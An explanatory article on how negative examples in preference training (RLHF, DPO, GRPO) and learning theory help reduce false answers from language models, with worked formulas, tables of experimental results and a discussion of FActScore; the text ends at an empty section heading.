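# How negative examples in human-feedback training reduce false answers from language models

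## What a negative example is and how training uses it

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, by estimating which token is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, with far less data, to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of what the resulting model writes is wrong, and the wrong sentences usually read as fluently as the right ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

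One way to reduce false answers from a language model is to train it on negative examples. A negative example is an answer marked as wrong, or as worse than another answer to the same prompt, and training makes the model less likely to give it. Negative examples often come in preference pairs, in which the better of two answers to a prompt is marked "chosen" and the worse is marked "rejected". The judge that marks the answers may be a person or a program.

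The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards those they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Researchers applied it to simulated robots and Atari games before language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO, 2024) later simplified parts of the procedure. None of these methods is specific to factual errors, so whether they reduce false answers depends on how well the feedback separates true answers from false ones.

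### False claims and unsupported claims

The word hallucination covers both false claims and unsupported claims. A false claim contradicts the facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. An unsupported claim is one that the supplied document, source or image does not back up, and it may still be true. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a summary that correctly describes water as odorless, which counts as a hallucination if the original passage describes water as having a smell.

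Much of the literature follows *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) in calling the two sides of this division factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. The older usage concerned only faithfulness to a source text. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term first described machine translations that were unrelated to the source sentence. Other definitions remain in use. *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality and measures some hallucinations against the model's training data, so an answer that matches that data but is now out of date does not count.

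A judge labeling training examples needs only the document and the answer to find an unsupported claim, but needs reliable knowledge of the subject to find a false one. The two standards can also conflict, since a judge who checks only against the passage about water would mark a true sentence as a negative example.

### Why imitation has no way to mark a falsehood

Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers by making every token in them more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes SFT and several other methods in a common form, in which a "gradient coefficient" multiplies the update for each token. A positive coefficient makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, so a developer can leave a fluent, false answer out of the data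 but cannot give its tokens a negative coefficient.

Making "Canberra" more likely indirectly makes at least one other answer less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. But the example does not identify "Sydney" as the answer that should become less likely, so the probability may come from other correct wordings of the same fact.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, show that the underlying objective, maximum likelihood, can favour a less accurate model over a more accurate one. They imagine a model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The answer is right, but the model has a very high loss whenever the training text words it differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, has a much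 lower loss. Their example concerns pre-training, where the text is far more varied than in a curated set of answers, but SFT minimises the same kind of loss.

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model produces several answers, a program discards the incorrect ones, and the model then learns to imitate the rest. The incorrect answers are left out of the training data, so they are not negative examples in the sense defined above.

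### RLHF step by step

RLHF normally starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT. Their procedure became a common template.

The model first produces several answers to each prompt, and people compare them. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that comparisons are easier to give than written demonstrations and do not require the judge to be able to produce a near-perfect answer. Comparisons are noisy, though; labellers on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

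The comparisons then serve to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between these numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

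Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the "winner"), $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser"), and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the pairs. The rejected answer appears with a minus sign, so its reward falls. Only the difference between the rewards matters, however, and adding the same constant to both changes nothing. A reward model therefore learns that one answer lost to another, which is weaker information than that the answer was false. If both answers in a pair are false, one of them still wins.

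In the last step the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the score. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. In practice, training subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the model now gives 20 times as often as the reference model did loses about 0.3 points. The penalty matters because the reward model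 is accurate only for text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, training can find answers that score highly for reasons no labeller would endorse.

Negative examples appear again at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues maximised the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares an answer's reward with the reward predicted by another network, the value function. The difference is called the advantage. If an answer does worse than predicted, its advantage is negative and training makes its tokens less likely. These negative examples are on-policy, meaning the model being trained has just produced them, so they reflect its current errors.

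### Direct preference optimization

RLHF in this form requires developers to train a reward model and then sample from the language model throughout the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both. They started from the known solution of the penalised objective. For any reward function, the best possible model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted:

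$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It involves a sum over every possible answer and is too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from the language model and the preference pairs:

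$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The gradient shows what a training step does with each answer. Writing $\hat r(x,y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

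Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the term $-\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ lowers the probability of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front weights the whole pair. It is large when the model still ranks the two answers wrongly and small once it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weight can make a model degenerate.

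In this example, the question asks for Australia's capital, the chosen answer names Canberra, the rejected answer names Sydney, and $\beta = 0.1$. The log-probabilities below are invented. The margin is how much the chosen answer's log-probability has risen since the start of training, minus how much the rejected answer's has risen.

| Stage | Log-probability, Canberra | Log-probability, Sydney | Margin | Weight on the pair |
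|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −30 | −25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Midway | −27 | −32 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Later | −24 | −39 | 20 | 0.12 |

At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. By the last row, the Canberra answer has risen by 6 and the Sydney answer has fallen by 14, so the margin is 20 and the weight is $\sigma(-0.1 \times 20) = \sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12. The pair now affects the model roughly a quarter as strongly as it did at the start. If training had gone the wrong way and reached a margin of −20, the weight would have been about 0.88.

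The margin measures change from the reference model, so training can leave a false answer more likely than the true one if the reference model strongly favoured it. In the first row, the false answer is about 150 times as likely as the true one, yet the weight is 0.5, the same as for a pair already in the right order. If the reference model had favoured Sydney by 25 units of log-probability instead of 5, Sydney would still be more likely than the true answer at a margin of 20, where the weight has already fallen most of the way to zero. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

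### Group relative policy optimization

GRPO is an online method, like PPO, but it needs no value function. For each question the current model produces a group of $G$ answers, and a reward model or an automated check (a verifier) gives them the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is negative exactly when it scores below the average of its group, and training then pushes down the probability of every token in the answer with equal weight. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and kept a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

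Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the model answers a question eight times. If four answers are wrong, each has an advantage of −1. If only one is wrong, the mean is 0.875, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the wrong answer has an advantage of about −2.6. If seven are wrong, each has an advantage of about −0.4, and the correct answer has one of about +2.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong.

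If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, but the advantages remain zero. So training does not penalize a falsehood that the model repeats every time, at least under a yes-or-no verifier. With finer scores, an answer's advantage still depends on the other answers, so an answer with one error can get a negative advantage if the others have none and a positive one if the others have five.

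The *DeepSeekMath* objective also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a 400-token wrong answer is penalized a quarter as much as each token in a 100-token wrong answer. *OR Else* mentions a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects an optimization bias towards longer responses.

### Where the negative examples come from

The formulas work in the same way whoever or whatever supplied the marks. Experiments on false answers have drawn on four main sources.

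The original way to choose negative examples is to have people compare answers, but this is expensive when they have to check whether the answers are true. Tian and colleagues cite estimates of about nine minutes for a professional to check one model-written biography and about $2,000 to check 505. A labeller with less time judges an answer by the general impression it makes.

An automated fact-checker can replace human raters in choosing between answers. Tian and colleagues had a program split each answer into claims and check them against Wikipedia. Of two answers to the same prompt, they preferred the one with the larger share of supported claims and used the other as the negative example. A negative example can be mostly correct. If one biography has 18 supported claims out of 20 and another has 16, the second is rejected, and DPO lowers the probability of its 16 supported claims along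 with the 4 unsupported ones.

The model's own low confidence can be used instead of a reference text to identify claims that are likely false. In Tian and colleagues' version, a program turns each claim into a question and the model answers it 20 times. The confidence score is the share of replies in the largest group of matching answers, so a claim about a birthplace scores 0.9 if the model names the same place 18 times. The method can be used on subjects that have no good reference text, but it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, because 20 identical wrong replies give a perfect score.

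Finally, researchers can create false answers deliberately. Chaduvula and colleagues prompted a language model to insert plausible but incorrect claims into correct answers, which gave them as many negatives as they needed. The drawback is that these errors come from a different process, so they may not resemble the mistakes that the model in training tends to make. Fact-checked samples from the model itself avoid this problem because the errors in them are the model's own.

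### FActScore and the length of answers

Many of the experiments measure their success with FActScore, and some use it to select the negatives as well. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed it for long answers, in which true and false statements are mixed, often within one sentence. The calculation has two steps. A person or a language model first breaks the answer $y$ into a list $A_y$ of atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A checker then decides, for every atomic fact, whether a chosen knowledge source $C$, usually Wikipedia, supports it. The score is the supported share:

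$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Every fact counts equally, so a wrong profession lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name does.

FActScore measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. He did, but Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention it, so FActScore counts the claim as an error. When three annotators with full access to the internet judged 786 claims, FActScore agreed with their majority verdict only 70% of the time. Min and colleagues had reported an error rate below 2%, but that figure concerns a model's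 overall score, measured against human labels that also relied on Wikipedia. Mistakes on single claims can cancel out in an average, but they do so less easily in training, where each one may turn a true statement into a negative example.

The score also measures only precision. It gives no credit for the number of correct facts and leaves out prompts the model declines to answer. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by abstaining more often or stating fewer facts. Training can deliberately encourage abstention with its own rewards, but shorter answers can raise the score without any change in what the model has learned.

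A model might give an answer with 20 claims. The first ten cover well-known matters such as nationality and profession, and nine of them are correct. The last ten go into detail, and seven of them are correct. The score is 16 out of 20, or 80%. If the model stops after the tenth claim, the score rises to 90%, but the reader gets nine correct facts instead of sixteen.

Real answers follow this pattern. Min and colleagues found markedly lower precision in the later parts of answers from all three systems they studied. Zhao and colleagues then varied the length by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words. They checked each claim against Wikipedia, then used Google Search if Wikipedia did not support it. Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500.

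They also tested whether early mistakes cause later ones. They falsified a detail in a biography's opening sentence, such as the date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was about 91% with or without the error. Precision declined more steeply when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. They conclude that the decline occurs mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably.

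A drop of four points is modest and comes from a single, fairly accurate model, but it is large enough to explain a small gain after training if the answers also became shorter. Counting correct and incorrect claims separately reveals this effect. In the example above, errors fall from four to one, but correct facts also fall from sixteen to nine.

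## What wrong answers teach that right answers do not

SFT can leave a false answer out of the training data but cannot mark it as false. This is a disadvantage only if an answer marked as false teaches the model something that more correct answers would not. An experiment on multiple-choice questions and a theorem about hallucination detectors suggest that it does, although neither tests RLHF or DPO.

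### Two copies of one model

To separate the effect of wrong answers from that of right ones, Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model. The positive copy learned from questions paired with correct answers and the negative copy from questions paired with incorrect ones. Both went through ordinary SFT, so the negative copy became more likely to give wrong answers. Those answers count against an option only later, in the scoring. The method, called Likra (for "likelihood ratio"), gives option $a$ for question $q$ the score

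$$s(a) = \log p_{+}(a \mid q) - \log p_{-}(a \mid q)$$

where $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ are the probabilities that the positive and the negative copy assign to the option. The option with the highest score is the method's answer.

One question in the experiment is which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. Suppose the positive copy gives table salt a log-probability of −6.0 and salt water −5.5 (the numbers are invented). On its own, it would wrongly choose salt water. If the negative copy gives table salt −7.5 and salt water −4.0, subtracting its log-probabilities from the positive copy's gives table salt a score of +1.5 and salt water −1.5, so the two copies together choose table salt. Using two copies also let Hamdan and Yuret vary the number of correct and incorrect examples separately, which is impossible with DPO's preference pairs.

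They tested the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Mistral-7B, an open model, answered 60.0% of the ARC test questions correctly before any fine-tuning. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding a negative copy trained on as many incorrect answers raised it to 81.2%. The other models and the second benchmark gave similar results:

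| Model | Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Correct answers only | With the negative copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

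The negative copy added between 12 and 18 points in every row. On ARC the gain came abruptly, between 64 and 256 incorrect examples. Going from 64 to 128 took eight more training steps and added nearly 15 points, whereas each doubling of the correct examples added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot contain the facts needed for the test questions. For example, the wrong answer that a flower becomes a leaf gives no information about chemical compounds. They conclude that the pre-trained model already had the knowledge and that the negative examples made it usable.

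The positive training was almost unnecessary. Replacing the positive copy with the original, untuned model preserved the shape of the learning curve and kept it far above that of SFT. The score in this version is $\log p_{\mathrm{base}} - \log p_{-}$. This is the reward from the DPO derivation for a model trained towards wrong answers, with the sign reversed and the factor $\beta$ omitted. Likra is therefore closer to a reward model than to a language model that has stopped giving false answers. (The next section describes a parallel in mathematics, where researchers trained on incorrect samples alone.)

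### Near-misses

Hamdan and Yuret also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. They trained three negative copies: one on wrong options for the same question, one on wrong options from other ARC questions, and one on text from an unrelated benchmark. For the question about compounds, examples of these were "salt water", "reduce the energy requirements" and "is playing the piano", respectively. All three copies improved on SFT, and more plausible wrong answers produced larger gains. Even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%. The idea that a near-miss teaches more than an obvious error goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning.

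Measurements on the test questions suggest why. The positive copy gave correct answers more probability than before, but lowered the probability of the most likely wrong option only slightly. The negative copy gave wrong options much more probability. It also gave correct answers less, although its fine-tuning had never included one. This agrees with the earlier point about Canberra and Sydney, that imitating the right answer does not single out the tempting wrong one.

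### Falsehood or the style of wrong options

The negative copy may instead have learned how test-writers phrase wrong options. Many benchmarks have such a style. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 87% on HellaSwag and 39% on MMLU, which includes questions from human examinations and where guessing gives 25%. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) point out a likely reason for the difference, which is that people wrote the correct endings in HellaSwag but a language model wrote the wrong ones. The HellaSwag gains in the table are therefore weak evidence that the negative copy recognises falsehood.

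ARC is a less clear case. When Balepur and colleagues prompted four models with only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, the models beat the baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. On ARC, however, they did worse when they judged each option by itself than when they saw all four together. Part of their success therefore came from comparing options, such as by spotting the odd one out. Likra cannot use such comparisons, because it scores each option separately. Fine-tuning can still pick up cues that prompting does not. When Chandak and colleagues prompted a model with only the options from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it got 23%. After they trained it on the options alone, it got 41%.

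In the control, the negative copy was trained on unrelated text, which contained neither ARC's wrong options nor plausible falsehoods, yet accuracy still rose from 66% to 70%. The scoring rule may explain this gain of about four points. A raw likelihood favours common phrases whatever the question is, and subtracting a second model's log-likelihood cancels some of that preference. The SFT baseline had no such correction, so subtracting the base model's log-likelihood from the SFT model's would be a fairer comparison. The remaining 11 points or so appeared only when the negative copy was trained on wrong options written for the same questions. Those options are both false and written in the test-writers' style, so either or both could explain the larger gain.

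Wrong options from other ARC questions make a better control, because they share the style but do not fit the question. They helped less than near-misses did, which is evidence that style is not the whole explanation. But these options are also off topic, so a negative copy trained on them can learn to recognise irrelevance, which helps little in a test where all four options are relevant. A more direct test would train the negative copy on the ordinary wrong options with the questions hidden. If accuracy stayed near 81%, style would be the likely cause.

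A second doubt is whether Likra's results carry over from choosing answers to writing them. Likra ranks options that somebody else has written, one of which is always true. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that the two-copy design makes it hard to generate text, and suggest using the method to check candidate answers. Choosing the right option is also easier than producing it. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems with and without answer options, and found that its multiple-choice results agreed only weakly with whether it could write the correct answer (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In 85% of the mismatches, the model chose the correct option but failed to write the correct answer. An ARC score of 81% therefore does not show how often the same model would give false answers in its own words.

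### Learning which statements are true

The theorem holds however the wrong options are phrased. It concerns a game that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study language learning. A "language" in this game is a set of strings, and here the unknown language $K$ is the set of all true statements. The learner has a numbered list of candidates $L_1, L_2, \dots$, possibly infinite, and knows that $K$ is on it. A collection that can be numbered this way is called countable. An opponent picks $K$ and shows its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually show every member. After each example, the learner names a candidate.

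The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right candidate. It has unlimited time and does not need to detect when it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit.

Correct examples never contradict a candidate that contains every true statement and some false ones as well. They only rule out a candidate that omits a true statement, which the opponent will eventually show. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved exactly when a learner can overcome this problem. As *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates her theorem, every candidate $L$ must have a "tell-tale", a finite set $T \subseteq L$ such that no other candidate contains $T$ and is also a proper subset of $L$. Once the learner has seen all of $T$, it can name $L$ without risking that the truth is a smaller candidate within $L$.

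The difficulty disappears if the opponent also shows false statements and labels every statement as true or false. Gold proved that identification is then possible for every countable collection. The learner names the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before $K$, and each eventually conflicts with a label.

### From identification to hallucination detection

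The theorem replaces the learner with a detector. Let $G$ be the set of statements that a language model can produce. The detector can check whether any particular statement is in $G$, and after each example it outputs a verdict on whether $G$ contains a statement outside $K$. It succeeds if its verdicts are correct from some point on.

If the detector is given only correct statements, this task is exactly as hard as identification. Suppose first that an algorithm can identify $K$. The detector runs it and checks more and more statements against the algorithm's current guess. Once the guess settles on $K$, any statement in $G$ but not in the guess proves that the model hallucinates, and the search eventually reaches such a statement if one exists.

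The other direction uses a detector to identify $K$. At each step the learner takes the candidates near the front of the list that contain every example so far. It runs the detector on each, as though that candidate were the output of a language model, and names the first one that passes. The examples eliminate any candidate that omits a true statement, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that includes a false one, so the learner settles on $K$. Together with Angluin's result, this means no detector can work from correct statements alone if some candidate in the collection lacks a tell-tale.

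A small example shows how the detector fails. Let the statements be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are true, or only those from 1 to some unknown $n$ are true. The model can output any of these numbers, so it hallucinates exactly when the second case holds.

The opponent first shows 1 repeatedly. If this went on forever, the truth would be just {1}, so a working detector must eventually output "hallucination". The opponent then repeats 2 until the detector outputs "hallucination" again, which it must do because the truth could be {1, 2}. The opponent does the same with 3, and so on. The full sequence contains every whole number, so it is a valid presentation of the case in which every number is true and the model never errs. Yet the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms, so it has failed. In Angluin's terms, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale,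 because any finite set of numbers with largest member $m$ also fits inside the smaller candidate {1, ..., $m$}.

A very simple detector is enough when it receives labelled false statements. It outputs "no hallucination" until it sees a statement labelled false that the model can produce, then outputs "hallucination" from then on. If the truth stops at 5, the number 6 eventually appears with the label "false". The model can output 6, so the detector switches to "hallucination" and stays correct. If every number is true, no false label ever appears and the detector is correct from the start. The same argument works for every countable collection, because any false statement in $G$ eventually appears with its label.

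### How far the theorem reaches

This detector does not generalise, because it can flag a false statement only after somebody has labelled that statement. It succeeds only if the labels eventually cover everything that can be said. In practice, labels cover a tiny share of possible answers, and a useful detector has to classify new ones. Gold's learner generalises only because it has a list that is certain to contain the truth.

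The definition of hallucination is also stricter than any practical one, since a model counts as hallucinating if $G$ contains a single false statement. Language models normally give every string of tokens some probability, however small, so by this definition they all hallucinate. The practical question is how often they do.

The negative half of the theorem also applies only to some kinds of fact. If one candidate contains "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the other contains "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a single correct statement is enough to choose between them. But correct statements can't rule out a false one that is compatible with all of them. For example, a list of the prizes a scientist won does not rule out another prize unless the reader knows the list is complete. Invented details in biographies are often of this kind.

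*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) is relevant to RLHF because it studies generators, and RLHF changes what a model generates. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm can learn from correct examples alone to produce only new, true statements. But their algorithm does this by narrowing its output, and it leaves out much of what is true. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that when correct examples are not enough to identify the right language in the collection, a broad family of generators, including models that predict one token after another, must either produce something false or miss something true. If the generator also learns from statements labelled as false, it can cover everything true and produce nothing false, for every countable collection. They take this as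 a sign that negative feedback after pre-training may be crucial, but their proof does not show that DPO or reinforcement learning would find such a generator.

### Mistaken labels and the number of negatives

A single wrong label can ruin the simple detector's verdict. If every number is true but a rater labels 6 as false, the detector outputs "hallucination" forever. If the stream is known to contain at most $k$ wrong labels, a detector could wait for $k+1$ "false" labels before changing its verdict. This works in the example because infinitely many numbers are false if the truth stops at some $n$. It would not work if the two candidates were all whole numbers and all whole numbers except 6, because if each number appears only once, a wrong label on 6 makes the two cases look identical.

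Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for pairs of statements. Their learner knows that exactly one statement in each pair is true, but not which one. This is less information than a preference pair gives. They work out exactly which collections remain identifiable when an opponent can corrupt up to $k$ pairs, and the condition gets stricter as $k$ grows. If the number of corrupted pairs has no upper limit, any two candidates can produce the same stream, even when the errors accumulate extremely slowly.

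Human judgements contain errors at a fairly steady rate, so the number of errors grows with the data. But the proof by Li and colleagues covers the case where an opponent chooses which judgements are wrong. If raters err independently and are right more often than not, repeated judgements of the same statement would average out the errors. Repetition does not help when most raters share the same misconception.

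The theory only loosely bounds how many labels a learner needs. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, with randomly drawn labelled statements, the probability of naming the wrong candidate after $n$ labels can fall exponentially, with a bound of the form $C e^{-cn}$. But $C$ and $c$ depend on the unknown distribution of statements. If $c$ were 0.01, about 70 more labels would halve the bound, but if it were 0.0001, halving it would take about 7,000.

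Other results are less encouraging, although they concern generation. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) let a generator check whether particular statements are true, and prove that any finite number of checks adds nothing to what it can eventually learn. In another paper with the same main title, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) found that learning from correct examples alone can require an infeasible number of them, even for regular languages, one of the simplest classes in formal language theory.

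In practice, detectors can work with far fewer labels, because they start from a pre-trained model and no opponent chooses the worst possible examples. Many of them are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared several on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Two came close to their best performance with 250 labelled examples, while a third did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) trained a probe to find hallucinated tokens in a model that answers questions about images. With 50 labelled tokens of each kind, the probe ranked a hallucinated token above a faithful one about 94% of the time, compared with 97% with roughly 2,400 of each.

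These numbers are within the same order of magnitude as the few hundred wrong answers in the Likra experiment, and the TruthfulQA result raises the same doubt. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, so a probe that learns quickly from the benchmark may be learning how people write false answers.

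## Where the probability goes when a wrong answer is pushed down

Training that makes a wrong answer less likely must make other answers more likely, because the probabilities still add up to one. The probability may move to the right answer or to another wrong one. In one experiment, models that learned only from their own incorrect solutions became much better at mathematics. In another, training meant to make chat models refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often.

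### Training on wrong answers alone

Reinforcement learning with a verifier normally uses both correct and incorrect answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained on each kind separately. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, and 7,500 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program scored each solution +1 if its final answer was correct and −1 if it was not. One copy of the model learned only from the correct solutions and another only from the incorrect ones, a method they call negative sample reinforcement. They compared both methods with PPO and GRPO, which use correct and incorrect solutions together.

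They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model writes $n$ solutions to a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct solutions out of 256, Pass@1 is 0.8% and Pass@256 is 100%. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether the model can reach the answer at all. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, were:

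| Training | MATH, k=1 | MATH, k=256 | AIME 2025, k=1 | AIME 2025, k=256 | AMC23, k=1 | AMC23, k=256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
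| Incorrect, plus correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on incorrect solutions alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO. Training on correct solutions alone gave similar accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems it had previously solved at least once in 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues link this to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. Entropy dropped quickly when the model trained only on correct solutions, but stayed close to its original level when the model trained only on incorrect ones.

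The advantage at $k=256$ is modest. On MATH and AMC23, the model trained on incorrect solutions matched the untrained model. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, it solved 16 and the untrained model solved 14.

Zhu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-4B with its "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering, turned off. Training on incorrect solutions alone raised its MATH score to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% that the original model gets in thinking mode, while training on correct solutions alone did not improve it. As in the Likra experiment, the negative examples seem to have brought out an ability that the model already had.

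### Two softmax steps

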